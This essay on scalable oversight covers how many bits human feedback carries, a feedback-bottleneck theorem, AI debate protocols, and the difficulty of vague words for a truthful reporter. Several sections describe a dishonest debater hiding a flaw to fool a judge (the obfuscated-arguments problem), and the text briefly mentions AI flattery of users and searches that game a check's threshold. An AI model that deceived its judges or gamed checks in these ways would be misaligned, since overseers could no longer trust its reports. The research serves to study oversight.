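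Finding the one good plan among 10¹⁰ candidates takes about 33 bits of information. People could find it in 34 answers if each question halved the remaining candidates. An approval or rejection only answers the question "Is it this one?" The answer is almost always "no", so each verdict carries on average about 3.5 billionths of a bit. At that rate, collecting 33 bits would take almost 10 billion verdicts, or 11 million years.

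### Comparisons, faulty parts and false approvals

Steinhardt replied that people could compare two bad plans and say which was better, and the AI could move in that direction. People would not have to wait for a plan they could approve. His example was an experiment in which a simulated robot learned to do a backflip. People judged which of two attempts was closer to a backflip. If they had said only whether each attempt succeeded, the robot would have had hardly anything to learn from.

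In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, the AI began with random movements. From time to time, a person saw two short video clips and chose the one that looked more like a backflip. The AI worked out which goal best explained these choices, practised towards it, and asked about the pairs of clips it was most uncertain about. It needed fewer than 1,000 bits of feedback and less than an hour of the person's time, while the simulated robot gathered about 70 hours of experience.

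If the person made nearly 1,000 comparisons in nearly an hour, each took about four seconds. Habryka's 10 hours is 9,000 times as long. At 10 hours per comparison, 1,000 comparisons would take one person 10,000 hours, or five years of full-time work, and twice that if every comparison involved two new plans. That is a lot of work, but far less than 11 million years.

Steinhardt suggested other ways to get more information from each evaluation. People could mark which part of a plan was unacceptable. If exactly one of the 100 steps in the water plan is at fault, and each is equally likely to be, identifying it adds 6.6 bits to the rejection. A sufficiently advanced AI could also use general information about people to predict which plans they would approve.

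Habryka granted that comparisons would help, but doubted that they would help enough. He expected bad plans to come from something structural in the way the AI makes plans, which would be hard to change. It may be impossible, for example, to turn a Go program that wins one game in 100,000 against an expert program into one that wins half. He also gave the example of reversing a hash function, which turns any file into a short code. Anyone can check whether a file produces a given code, but finding such a file is very hard because a near miss gives no clue about where to look next.

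Whether approval is too sparse a signal therefore depends largely on how much the AI can learn from near misses. A robot that lands on its back has come closer to a backflip than one that falls over at the start. Many faults in the water plan probably also vary by degree. A plan that raises bills by 30 per cent is closer to acceptable than one that doubles them, and the AI can learn from the difference. Learning is harder when a plan looks as good as its rivals until a rare drought in year nine, because evaluators may see no difference to report.

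Evaluators also make mistakes, and another commenter, JBlack, argued that these limit how rare good plans can be. Suppose people wrongly approve one bad plan in a million. If there are 10¹⁰ bad plans for every good one, they will approve about 10,000 bad plans for each good one. Steinhardt answered that people can check again and combine different sources of information. If a second check also wrongly approves one bad plan in a million, independently of the first, only about one bad plan will get through for every 100 good ones. JBlack objected that the errors would not be independent. Two officials who have never heard of sinking land will both approve the same bad plan, and asking a third official from the same office will not help.

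Steinhardt eventually agreed that 33 bits was far too optimistic, and gave a 50 per cent chance that the true number was between 1,000 and 100,000. At 10 hours a bit, that is 5 to 500 years of full-time work, which a large organisation could divide among many people. The range is a personal guess, and 10 hours of thought may well give less than a full bit. Still, it answers the original form of Habryka's objection, because nobody has to wait for one approval in 10 billion. Habryka's doubt about structural causes remains, since evaluators may supply thousands of bits about plans that are all bad for the same reason.

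### Feedback as a narrow channel

*The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025), a preprint by an independent researcher, tries to replace such guesses with a theorem. It describes feedback as a message that passes through two stages. What a person truly wants, U, shapes a judgement, H, which the person then expresses as feedback, Y. Each stage can lose information, because the person may not think through all their priorities and a "yes" or "no" cannot express everything they did think through. The feedback can carry no more information about U than the stage with less capacity can transmit.

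The theorem gives a minimum for the AI's average loss, R, on a scale from 0 to 1:

R ≥ (ε + Δ) × (1 − (C + log 2) / log M)₊.

M is the number of targets the person might have in mind, and log M is the information needed to identify one. C is the capacity of the feedback, which is the most information about the target that it can carry. ε is the most that the AI loses if it chooses the action that fits the target, and Δ is the least it loses on top of that if it chooses an action that fits another target. The log 2 equals one bit and comes from Fano's inequality, on which the proof depends. The plus sign means that a negative value in the brackets counts as zero.

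Suppose that the region might have any one of 1,024 sets of priorities, and that the AI has a version of the water plan to suit each. The right version gives a loss of at most 0.1, and every other version gives at least 0.6. Picking out the right one takes 10 bits. If the officials' feedback carries at most 4 bits, then

R ≥ 0.6 × (1 − (4 + 1) / 10) = 0.3.

The AI would need feedback with a capacity of at least 6.5 bits to reduce the average loss to 0.15. With about a million possible sets of priorities instead of 1,024, it would need at least 14 bits. The required capacity grows in proportion to log M, and Cao takes this to mean that an AI needs richer feedback if it must serve many different values.

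The bound can be far below the true minimum average loss. If 4 bits means the officials choose one of 16 replies, the AI can respond with at most 16 of the 1,024 versions. It is then right at most 1.6 per cent of the time, and its average loss is at least 0.59, almost twice the theorem's bound.

Cao also concludes that collecting more labels cannot by itself bring the loss below the bound. The theorem assumes that the AI acts on a single piece of feedback about each target, so every new label comes with a new target. That assumption often fails. The region's priorities, for example, stay much the same from one verdict to the next. If the officials give three replies about the same priorities, and each carries 4 bits about a different aspect, the AI receives 12 bits. It needs only 10, so the bound falls to zero.

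More labels don't help if they all reflect the same limited judgement. Officials who have never thought about the wetland will leave it out of every verdict. The limit on the first stage, from what people want to what they judge, then applies to all the labels together. Informing the officials would help more than collecting more labels, and the reporter's answers are one way to do that.

The result also depends heavily on two other assumptions. The possible targets must be equally likely, whereas an AI that has learned from human writing can dismiss many of them before the first verdict, such as any that favor poisoned water. The targets must also be far enough apart that every mistake causes a large loss. Cao's example is ranking items by preference, where the loss is the share of pairs in the wrong order. For 100 consequences of the water plan, two different orders may disagree about only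 one of the 4,950 pairs. If M includes every possible order, then even with just 100 bits of feedback for a task that requires 525, the theorem guarantees only that the loss is at least 0.00016. A smaller set of orders that differ more from each other can give a stronger bound, but someone has to find such a set for each task.

The theorem also leaves C unknown. Cao leaves measuring the capacity of real feedback to later work, so the formula does not yet give a number of bits to check against Steinhardt's estimate. Cao also suggests that once feedback has conveyed all it can about people's values, more training makes an AI fit the quirks of the feedback, which would be consistent with reports of AI systems that flatter their users. The theorem allows this explanation but does not prove it.

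### Graded labels

Each verdict can carry up to two bits instead of one if the officials compare two plans using four labels, from "much better" to "much worse", rather than just "better" and "worse".

The strength of a preference matters whenever outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the officials prefer plan A to plan B because it costs each household $2 a year less, and prefer B to plan C because C ruins a wetland. The AI learns the order A, B, C from the answers "better" and "worse". It then has to choose between B and a fourth plan that is equally likely to turn out like A or like C, and the order does not settle this choice. If the AI also knows that A is slightly better than B and that B is much better than C, it has good reason to choose B.

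An AI can sometimes infer how strong a preference is from many two-option labels, because people tend to choose less consistently when the options are close. If officials choose A over B 60 times out of 100 and B over C 95 times out of 100, the second preference is probably stronger. But this method uses 200 labels to learn what two graded labels could have shown, and it fails if the officials always notice the $2 and therefore choose A every time.

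The main argument against graded labels is that people use scales differently, so one official's "much better" may be another's "slightly better". Suppose the direction, meaning which plan is better, is always right and equally likely to favor either plan, while the strength is wrong one time in five and both strengths are equally common. The strength then adds only 0.28 bits of information to the direction's 1 bit, for a total of 1.28. It is still worth asking for, because an official who has already spent 10 hours on two plans can add it in a few seconds.

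A written reason could give the AI more information than a verdict alone. Saunders's figures for typical English imply that 10 words carry about 27 bits, although many of those bits will have nothing to do with values. An official who rejects a plan and writes "the wells would drain the wetland" gives the AI a reason to avoid every other plan that drains it, including plans without wells.

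## Checking a long computation with a few human judgements

One yes/no answer is enough to decide whether the water plan has a particular property, as with the diamond, even though twenty cannot convey everything the plan will do. This is the strongest reply to the counting argument. Complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems require, strengthens it by showing that, under certain conditions, a person can settle a dispute about an enormous computation by judging one small part of it, without trusting either side.

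### Identifying and deciding

The water plan lasts about 520 weeks and the region has 1,000 districts, so there are 520,000 combinations of district and week in which the taps could run dry. Specifying every combination in which they will run dry could take as many as 520,000 bits, but it takes only one bit to answer the question "Is there any week in which some district has no tap water for more than 48 hours?"

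A question of the form "Is there any...?" leaves the search to the AI, which has to consider all 520,000 cases but reports only whether it found one.

A "yes" is easier to check than a "no". After a "yes", the officials can ask 19 more questions to find the district and the week, then examine that case themselves. No single case can confirm a "no", but the officials can accept it because their reporter is truthful. People who did not trust the reporter could reward a second AI for finding a counterexample.

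### Halving a dispute

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AIs by having two of them compete in an argument before a human judge, who decides which one gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

Suppose two AIs, Alice and Bob, disagree about how full the main reservoir will be when the water plan ends. Alice's figure comes from a simulation that advances about five minutes at a time, so ten years take a million steps. Each step is simple arithmetic on the previous level, the inflow and the withdrawals. Bob says her final figure is wrong, and the judge doesn't have time to check every step.

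Alice first states the level after 500,000 steps. If Bob thinks this figure is wrong, they turn to the first half of the simulation. If he accepts it, they turn to the second half, because he must believe that her final figure does not follow from it. Alice states the level in the middle of the disputed half, and Bob chooses again. Twenty rounds reduce a million steps to one, since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. The judge then checks whether the level after that step follows from the level before it.

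This procedure favors whoever is right. If Alice's final figure is false, Bob can always choose a stretch that begins with a true figure and ends with a false one. Once the stretch is narrowed to a single step, the judge can see the mistake. If all of Alice's figures are true, Bob has no false step to show the judge. A billion steps would take 30 rounds instead of 20, and the judge would still check only one step.

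Irving and colleagues note that halving works only for deterministic simulations, in which the same starting point always leads to the same result. If the simulation draws its rainfall at random, Alice and Bob can get different levels without either making a mistake. They could avoid this by agreeing on the rainfall beforehand.

### What debate can settle in theory

To find out which questions the method can settle, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a computer program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. On its own, this judge can settle only questions whose answers are easy to compute. If an AI proposes a solution, the judge can also settle questions whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. A second AI that looks for flaws in the solution extends the range further, and each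 later reply may extend it again.

The theorem shows that debates with perfect play can settle every problem in PSPACE if the number of replies can grow polynomially with the length of the question. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A computer with 300 bits of memory has 2³⁰⁰ possible states, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, and might pass through most of them before it finished, but 300 halvings would reduce the whole run to one step.

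The theorem assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power. Without it, an honest Alice could not know the midpoint of such a run. Irving and colleagues offer the result as an analogy and do not expect real AI systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) designed protocols in which the honest AI doesn't need unlimited computing power. In the simplest one, Alice writes out all her reasoning, Bob points to one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks that step. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the reasoning is. The honest AI's work grows only slightly faster than the work of solving the problem with nobody to convince, and it can win even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. In one of their examples, people would judge a few sentences of a legal contract,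 where a misplaced comma can cost millions, instead of reading it all.

For purely mathematical questions, one untrusted AI can be enough, because classic theorems show how a weak checker can verify a PSPACE computation by questioning a single powerful machine. But these methods need a precise definition of every step, and nobody can write one for human judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the classic theorems fail when a computation relies on answers from a source that nobody can look inside, and they use competition between two AIs to get around this. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) gives conditions under which a single AI is still enough. One condition is that the result would stay the same if a small fraction of the human judgements were wrong.

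### What the theorem assumes

The 2024 theorem applies only to reasoning that a careful person could check in full, given enough time, although nobody ever does. Both AIs must also predict human judgements accurately. Because people disagree and make mistakes, small changes in their answers must not change the result too much.

In the theorem, a number K measures this last condition. If the share of people who would say "yes" to each question shifts slightly, the probability of the final result can shift by at most K times as much. K is small if the result is an average of many villagers' opinions, and large if the result is whether an odd number of villagers said "yes", because one changed answer reverses it. The number of human judgements needed grows with K² but not with the length of the reasoning.

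A constant number of human judgements can still be very large. When people may disagree about a step, Alice states what share of them would say "yes" to it. If Bob challenges her figure, the judge asks a sample of people. With K equal to 1, Alice loses if her figure differs from the sample's by about 0.17 percentage points or more. The published protocol needs about 20 million answers to measure the share that finely. Even then, the protocol guarantees the right side only a 60 per cent chance of winning, so people would have to run the debate several times. A version designed for practical use could probably use far fewer answers, but measuring any opinion to within 0.17 percentage points takes hundreds of thousands.

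If everyone would give the same answer, the judge needs to read very few bits. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, counted the bits that a judge must read when both debaters have unlimited computing power. Suppose Alice's reasoning consists of a million elementary operations, each combining two earlier bits into a new one. The judge reads 20 bits to learn which operation Bob disputes and three more to check it.

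The doubling from Twenty Questions also sets a minimum on how many bits a judge must read. A judge who reads k bits has fewer than 2ᵏ places to look, so if the result depends on every bit of a million-bit input, the judge must read about 20. The paper is too optimistic in concluding that around 20 are enough for such an input however complex the problem is. By the same method, a computation with 10¹² operations would take 43, which is still very few for a computation of that length.

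### Debates about pictures

In 2018, language models were too weak to debate in words, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole image. One named the correct digit, the other named a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge, a neural network that saw only those pixels. Neither program could misreport a pixel, but the one defending the wrong digit could choose misleading ones. The table shows how often the judge was right with random pixels and how often the program naming the correct digit won.

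| Pixels revealed | Random pixels | Debate, liar can change its answer | Debate, liar commits to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The judge had to choose among ten digits when shown random pixels, but only between two when the liar committed to a digit. This easier choice does not explain the improvement, because the liar could play a separate game for each of the nine wrong digits and won if any of them fooled the judge. Commitment mattered a great deal because it stopped the liar from adapting its digit to the pixels already shown. The experiment provides little evidence about human judges, and the programs chose their moves by testing possible games on the same judge they had to convince.

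People have played a similar game with photographs of a cat or a dog. The debaters may say anything, but each can reveal only one pixel. Alice might say that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. If Bob says the green is a blade of grass, she can reply that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. They continue until they disagree about a single pixel. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* quotes Christiano describing his own pixel game, which moved in the same way from "It's a cat because it has pointy ears" to the angle between two lines at the edge of an ear. Irving and colleagues, like Christiano, had the informal impression that the honest player has the advantage. These impressions are not independent, since Christiano is one of the three people who proposed debate.

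Researchers later tested debate on questions about long articles, with debaters quoting short passages to a judge who had not read the text. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) measures how much a judge learned by comparing the probability the judge assigned to the correct answer before and after the debate, and expresses the gain in bits. A judge who goes from 50 to 90 per cent has gained 0.85 bits. Debates between people took significantly fewer rounds than the other arrangements in the experiment.

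### Flaws that neither side can find

In the reservoir dispute, Bob can find Alice's mistake by running the simulation himself. In other disputes, both AIs may know that an argument contains a mistake without being able to find it. Beth Barnes described this as the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after it had appeared in experiments. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains it with an example credited to her.

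Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, although it is the product of two large primes. Both AIs can use a quick test to learn that the number has factors, but the test does not reveal them, and nobody knows a method that would find them in a reasonable time. Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he can only guess which. He picks a range, Alice divides it into ten again, and after a few rounds he is almost certainly looking at a range with no factor in it, so he loses even though he is right that the number is not prime.

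The officials are better off than the judge of this debate because, if they asked whether the number is prime, their truthful reporter could run the quick test and answer "no" without finding a factor. But the example also shows that an AI may be unable to complete the search that an "Is there any...?" question calls for. If each of the plan's 120 months can be wet or dry, there are about 10³⁶ possible sequences. An AI asked whether any of them would empty the reservoir can report only which answer it thinks more likely, unless it can check them all or find a general proof.

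Prover-estimator debate is meant to fix this problem by having Bob give each claim a probability instead of picking out the false one. Alice then has to choose a claim he has misjudged and say whether his figure is too high or too low. If one of the ten claims is false and neither AI knows which, Bob can give each a 10 per cent chance of being false. Alice will probably choose a true claim, for which his estimate is only 10 percentage points out. If she hides the flaw among ten more claims in the next round, he will probably be only one point out. Her reward depends on the size of his error, so she gains very little.

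The 2025 paper proves that, averaged over many questions, an honest Bob can hold a dishonest Alice to a low score with computing effort comparable to hers. This comparison treats the number of claims in each round as fixed. The bound on Bob's effort grows roughly eightfold with each extra claim, or about a billionfold for ten claims, so Alice would have to divide her arguments into very few parts at a time. The July 2026 revision corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier version.

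Bob's new task also makes some true arguments impossible to defend. If an argument needs all of its many claims to be true, he can defeat it by expressing a little doubt about each. The protocol therefore guarantees a win for an honest Alice only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its claims have little effect on the conclusion.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems, with a guarantee for each individual question. In its example, a claim counts as true if most of the published papers on it are correct and support it. Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers are correct and support the claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and have at least a one in four chance of catching her, without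 knowing beforehand which papers are bad. If Alice says that only 50 of the 99 support the claim, a single bad paper can reverse the result, and a random pick may find it only one time in 50. The protocol lets Bob reject such an argument as too sensitive.

If each paper's support depends on a similar vote among 99 further claims, and each of those claims depends on another such vote, Bob's chance of catching a lie is at least (1/4)³, or one in 64. With 191 runs of the debate, each ending in one human judgement, he would have a 95 per cent chance of catching it. Checking everything would take about 970,000 judgements. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better on such arguments if it can ask for human judgements but cannot examine how they are made. Their minimum number of judgements includes those that the AI predicts for itself.

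Checking only a few claims works worst for arguments in which every claim must be true, such as a "no" to an "Is there any...?" question. If one of the water plan's 100 steps poisons a well, "No step of the water plan poisons a well" is false, but a random pick would find that step only one time in 100. With only 100 steps this hardly matters, because an AI can examine them all and show the officials the bad one. It matters when each step divides into 100 parts, each part into 100 more, and so on until no AI can examine everything. How many judgements people need to make therefore depends on whether an AI can find the flaw.

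### The step that reaches the judge

The judge does not have to understand the whole argument. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long in a field the judge has never studied. The debaters narrow their dispute to one inference, which the judge may be able to check from its form without knowing what the terms mean. Much of the water plan should be checkable in this way. For example, the claim that no household's bill will double can be broken into smaller claims about tariffs, meter readings and multiplication.

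Claims that rest on many weak pieces of evidence are harder to divide. One example is a forecast that local managers will still be maintaining the new wells in year nine. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each piece, so that an opponent can attack a weak one only if the other side has overstated it. They concede that people often find such arguments hard to judge. Some expert judgements, such as the hydrologist's sense that the wells are too close together, may not divide at all.

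The last step must also have a right answer. A judge can check whether a bill has doubled. But if Alice and Bob agree on every fact about the farmer who loses some of her water, and disagree only about whether this harms her, they can't narrow their disagreement any further by splitting the computation in half.

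## A strawberry, a ship and a park rule: words with borderline cases

Alice and Bob's disagreement about the farmer is about a word, and a truthful reporter faces the same difficulty. It may know everything relevant to a yes/no question and still have no correct answer, because people have never settled whether a word in the question applies to such a case.

Some unclear questions only need rewording. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) distinguishes ambiguity, in which a word has several distinct meanings, from vagueness, in which a single meaning has no sharp boundary. If the officials ask whether the new water supply will be "reliable", they may mean that the taps will rarely run dry or that the water quality will rarely vary, and they can reword the question to say which. "Rarely" would still be vague, just as "tall" is vague although everyone knows what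 it means.

### Four border cases

Christiano and colleagues discuss four borderline cases in the appendix that defines narrow elicitation, to show what they want from a reporter. But they think researchers should mostly ignore such cases and look for questions that a training method gets clearly wrong.

In one case, an AI's owner asks it to create a strawberry on a plate from scratch. The reporter does not have to answer "Is that really a strawberry?" correctly, because it is unclear which arrangements of atoms count as one. But it must not claim that somebody picked the strawberry from a plant. It may say that the atoms came together by chance, or that something happened that the owner could not understand. If the AI might have made the plant too, the owner can ask where the plant came from, then where its seed came from, and so on back to a plant that was growing before the AI did anything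 unusual.

The ship of Theseus is an ancient puzzle about whether a ship is still the same ship after its owners have replaced every plank, one at a time. Christiano and colleagues work through it with a chair. An AI that describes the world as constantly changing physical fields may have no notion of a lasting chair, but if someone asks at 7:06 whether this is the chair from 7:05, and nobody has touched it, the AI should answer "yes". If someone has swapped it for an identical chair, it is plainly wrong to say that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it. That explanation is also wrong if someone replaced the chair piece by piece during the minute, although it is then less clear whether it is still the same chair.

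In the miasma case, people mistakenly believe that bad air, or miasma, causes flu, while the AI knows about viruses. If ten people catch flu at a party, Christiano and colleagues want the reporter to say that miasma was present, because people use the word for whatever makes guests fall ill together. If someone poisoned the guests instead, the reporter should say there was no miasma, even though the pattern of illness is the same. The reporter does not have to teach anyone about viruses. Christiano and colleagues hold this view less firmly than the others, because the idea of miasma is too crude to support many clear statements.

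In the last case, tiny machines sit among Bob's neurons. Alice asks him for a random number between 1 and 10, and he says "7" because of something a machine did. The reporter is allowed to attribute this answer to randomness, because a human observer expects no better explanation and knows as little about the detailed chemistry of neurons as about the machines. Alice then asks for the capital of France, and Bob says "Paris". If a machine has replaced the part of his brain that stored this fact, the reporter must not say that he answered from what he learned at school.

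### Asking why a thing looks as it does

In each case, Christiano and colleagues care more about why a thing looks as it does than about what it is. Suppose a camera shows healthy, happy people. The ordinary explanation is that they are leading normal lives and the camera works. The same picture could come from a film held up to the lens, from lifelike automata, from actors, or from real people whose neurons are under outside control. A film could show almost anything, so it would show normal life only because someone deliberately made it that way. The ordinary explanation is clearly true or clearly false, even though "Are these the same people as yesterday?" may have no clear answer.

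The owner can ask this as a yes/no question, such as "Does the chair look the same because nobody has changed it?" As with the diamond, a "no" is enough to raise the alarm.

Asking why something looks normal helps the officials less, because this method exposes hidden interference, and the water plan interferes openly with most of what they care about. Suppose that the plan moves a village off land that a reservoir will flood, and that builders put up the same church and houses, stone by stone, on the hill above, for the same families. "Will the village survive?" is much like the question about the ship. The reporter can truthfully say that the village looks the same because builders moved it, but the officials already know this, since the move is one of the 100 steps. If they have promised that no village will disappear, they need to know whether a moved village counts as a surviving one,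 and knowing how it was moved doesn't settle that.

### One dry day at a time

Gradual change makes many words besides "same" hard to apply. The classic example is the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap. Taking one grain from a heap of sand leaves a heap, so it seems that someone could remove every grain, one at a time, and still have a heap.

The officials meet the paradox when they ask whether a certain marsh will still be a wetland at the end of year ten. Suppose the ground there is now under water for 300 days a year, and the plan will reduce this number. The argument then runs:

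1. Ground that is under water for 300 days a year is a wetland.
2. If ground that is under water for n days a year is a wetland, so is ground that is under water for n − 1 days.
3. So ground that is never under water is a wetland.

The conclusion follows after 300 uses of the second premise. Both premises look true, but the conclusion is absurd, and philosophers disagree about what is wrong with the argument. Suppose the reporter knows the marsh will be under water for exactly 70 days a year, and that this is a borderline case. Philosophers will then also disagree about what the reporter should say.

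Timothy Williamson holds that the second premise is false. He thinks one day in the series makes the difference between a wetland and dry land, but nobody can know which. How people use the word "wetland" fixes the boundary, but so intricately that slightly different usage would have moved it without anyone noticing. Someone who named the right day would only have been lucky. On this view, "Will it still be a wetland?" always has a true answer. A reporter that is honest in Friedl and colleagues' sense would give the answer it thinks more probable, and could be wrong. Williamson's argument depends on the limits of human judgement, so perhaps an AI with a finer grasp of usage could find the boundary. But many people find it hard to believe that usage picks out a single day. Even if it does, the officials have little reason to care whether the marsh is just above or just below the boundary,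 because the difference doesn't affect any bird or plant in it.

Kit Fine developed a different answer in the 1970s. People could make "wetland" precise in many ways without misusing it. Suppose they could set the minimum at any number of days from 21 to 120. A statement is true if it is true under all of these minimums, false if it is false under all of them, and otherwise neither. The reporter should then answer "yes" for 120 days or more, "no" for 20 or fewer, and neither for 70. The second premise is false on this theory too, because under each minimum there is a point where one day makes the difference between wetland and not. Oddly, the theory also makes it true that "There is a smallest number of days that makes a wetland", although it is not true of any particular number that it is the smallest.

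Other philosophers hold that truth comes in degrees. With the same figures, "It is a wetland" might be completely true at 120 days, half true at 70 and completely false at 20, with each lost day in that range lowering its truth by a hundredth. Each use of the second premise is then at least 99 per cent true, which is why the premise is so tempting, but the small losses add up over 100 days. On this view, the reporter should answer with a number.

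Fine objected that this gives strange results for combined statements. By the usual rule, "A and B" is only as true as its less true part. At 70 days, "It is a wetland" and "It is not a wetland" are each half true, so "It is a wetland and it is not a wetland" is also half true. On Fine's own theory that statement is false, because it is false for every possible minimum. An official might also mistake a degree of truth for a probability. A reporter's answer of "0.5" here reflects no uncertainty about the water, and it doesn't mean that the marsh has an even chance of surviving.

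### The answer "borderline"

The officials could allow a third answer, "borderline", which would let one reply carry up to 1.58 bits, but they would then need to know where the borderline cases begin. In the example, the marsh is a clear wetland at 120 days and a borderline one at 119. Anyone who doubts that a single day can turn a wetland into dry land should also doubt that it can turn a clear wetland into a borderline one. Some numbers near 120 are therefore borderline cases of "borderline", which philosophers call higher-order vagueness. A fourth answer for those cases would also have unclear boundaries.

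No set of allowed answers removes the problem. Suppose the officials ask about every number of days from 300 down to 0. The reporter starts with "yes" and ends with "no", so its reply must first change at some particular number, whether to "no", "borderline" or silence, even if the word itself has no sharp boundary.

The officials can avoid the word "wetland" and ask how many days a year the marsh will be under water. The number is between 0 and 365, which gives 366 possibilities, so nine yes/no answers are enough to find it. The officials then decide for themselves what to call the result. This is more work if being a wetland also depends on the ground's soil, plants, birds and connection to a river. If each of these five measurements took nine answers, the officials would need 45 answers and would still have to weigh the measurements against one another.

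They could instead ask whether the marsh will stay wet for at least 60 days, which is a single question with a clear answer. The danger is that an AI searching for plans that pass this test may tend to find ones that keep the marsh wet for exactly 60 days, just as the search in the SmartVault favors whatever looks good on camera.

### Things that nobody provided for

A precise minimum also fails if the plan produces something the minimum's writers never imagined, such as a marsh under a plastic roof that pipes keep wet for 60 days a year. Friedrich Waismann described this problem in the 1940s and called it open texture. Chemists have exact tests for gold, but a substance might pass all of them and also give off a new kind of radiation. The existing use of the word "gold" doesn't settle whether that substance would be gold. Waismann thought of open texture as the possibility of vagueness.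 People can make a vague word more precise, but they can't write rules for every situation that might arise.

The manufactured strawberry is a case of open texture. Until someone could build one from atoms, nobody needed to decide whether a strawberry has to grow on a plant. The chair that someone replaces piece by piece is closer to ordinary vagueness, because it lies on a scale with two clear ends. The officials can foresee the unclear cases in between and agree in advance how to treat them. They can't do this for kinds of objects they haven't thought of, and a ten-year plan from an inventive AI may well contain several.

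Suppose the water plan adds engineered bacteria to the mains that digest pollutants and are safe to drink. A regional law forbids "contaminated" water, and inspectors have always treated bacteria as contamination because they were a sign of sewage. The people who wrote the law never considered bacteria added deliberately to remove pollutants. The reporter can give the species, the number in each glass and their effect on everyone who drinks them, but these facts don't settle whether the water is contaminated.

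### No vehicles in the park

Lawyers have argued about such cases since 1958, when H. L. A. Hart and Lon Fuller debated a rule against vehicles in a park. Hart said the rule clearly covers ordinary cars, even if it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. Fuller replied that even clear cases depend on what a rule is for. He imagined patriots who want to put a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is obviously a vehicle, but it does not endanger anyone as traffic would. The bacteria in the mains raise the same conflict, since they break the law's usual wording but serve its purpose.

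To test how people judge such conflicts, researchers told 272 volunteers, most without legal training, about a restaurant that banned dogs after one had annoyed the customers. Each volunteer judged four of eight cases. Ninety-seven per cent said that a badly behaved dog broke the rule, and 7 per cent said that a goldfish did. They split almost evenly on a guide dog, with 48 per cent saying it broke the rule, although they had all read the same description of the case and the same reason for the rule. The researchers recruited the volunteers through social media, so the exact shares may not hold for the general public.

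A second experiment gave 200 volunteers four rules, including the one about vehicles in the park and one against shoes in the house. Some acts broke a rule's wording but not its purpose, such as trying on brand-new shoes indoors. Volunteers had an estimated 62 per cent chance of calling such an act a violation. The estimate was 22 per cent for acts that defeated the purpose without breaking the wording, such as walking in with muddy bare feet. Most people therefore sided with Hart on these rules, but a large minority did not. People with legal training showed the same pattern.

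Verdicts also depended on what else the researchers asked. In one experiment, 364 people rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that someone had broken a rule. Breaking only the wording and defeating only the purpose scored nearly the same, at 3.46 and 3.54. When the researchers also asked whether the person deserved moral blame, the score for breaking only the wording rose to 4.58, while the other stayed at 3.45. People seem to have taken the question about the rule more literally once they could express blame separately. Similarly, the officials may mean something narrower by "contaminated" water if they also ask whether anyone did wrong. A reporter would have to know which other questions they are asking to answer in the sense they mean.

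Looking the word up may not help either, because dictionaries and databases of ordinary usage can support different criteria for the same word.

### How consistently language models judge rules

Language models will give a definite verdict on almost any such case, but small changes in the question can reverse it. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models 138 imaginary insurance disputes. Each depended on how ordinary speakers understand a word or phrase, such as whether a satellite navigation system is a car "accessory". The researchers worded every question in nine ways, with changes such as swapping "yes or no" for "no or yes" or asking whether the customer was *not* covered. All nine wordings produced the same verdict in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute.

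Much of this reflects poor handling of negation and is weak evidence about vague words. The models were also small or old by the standards of 2026. GPT-4, the strongest of them, gave the same verdict for at least seven of the nine wordings in 125 of the 138 disputes. More than 1,300 American English speakers had judged the same disputes in an earlier experiment, about 30 per dispute. With its best wording, and a threshold that the researchers fitted to the human answers, GPT-4 predicted the majority view 83 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for always answering "covered". In one dispute, a sculptor with insurance against "escape of water" fills her bathtub with paint, and the tub cracks. GPT-4's output strongly favored coverage, but only 17 per cent of people agreed.

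Models also disagree with each other. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) asked five models whether replies from real chatbot conversations complied with 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's principles for its model Claude. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For a rule that a reply must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85 per cent of them.

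He and colleagues measured disagreement as entropy, so five model judges who split three to two score 0.97 bits and five who agree score zero. They then took the five rules that caused the most disagreement and told every judge to follow the same principle of interpretation, such as reading a rule narrowly or broadly. This usually lowered the entropy. A shared principle makes the answers more predictable, but telling every judge to read "contaminated" narrowly does not make that reading correct.

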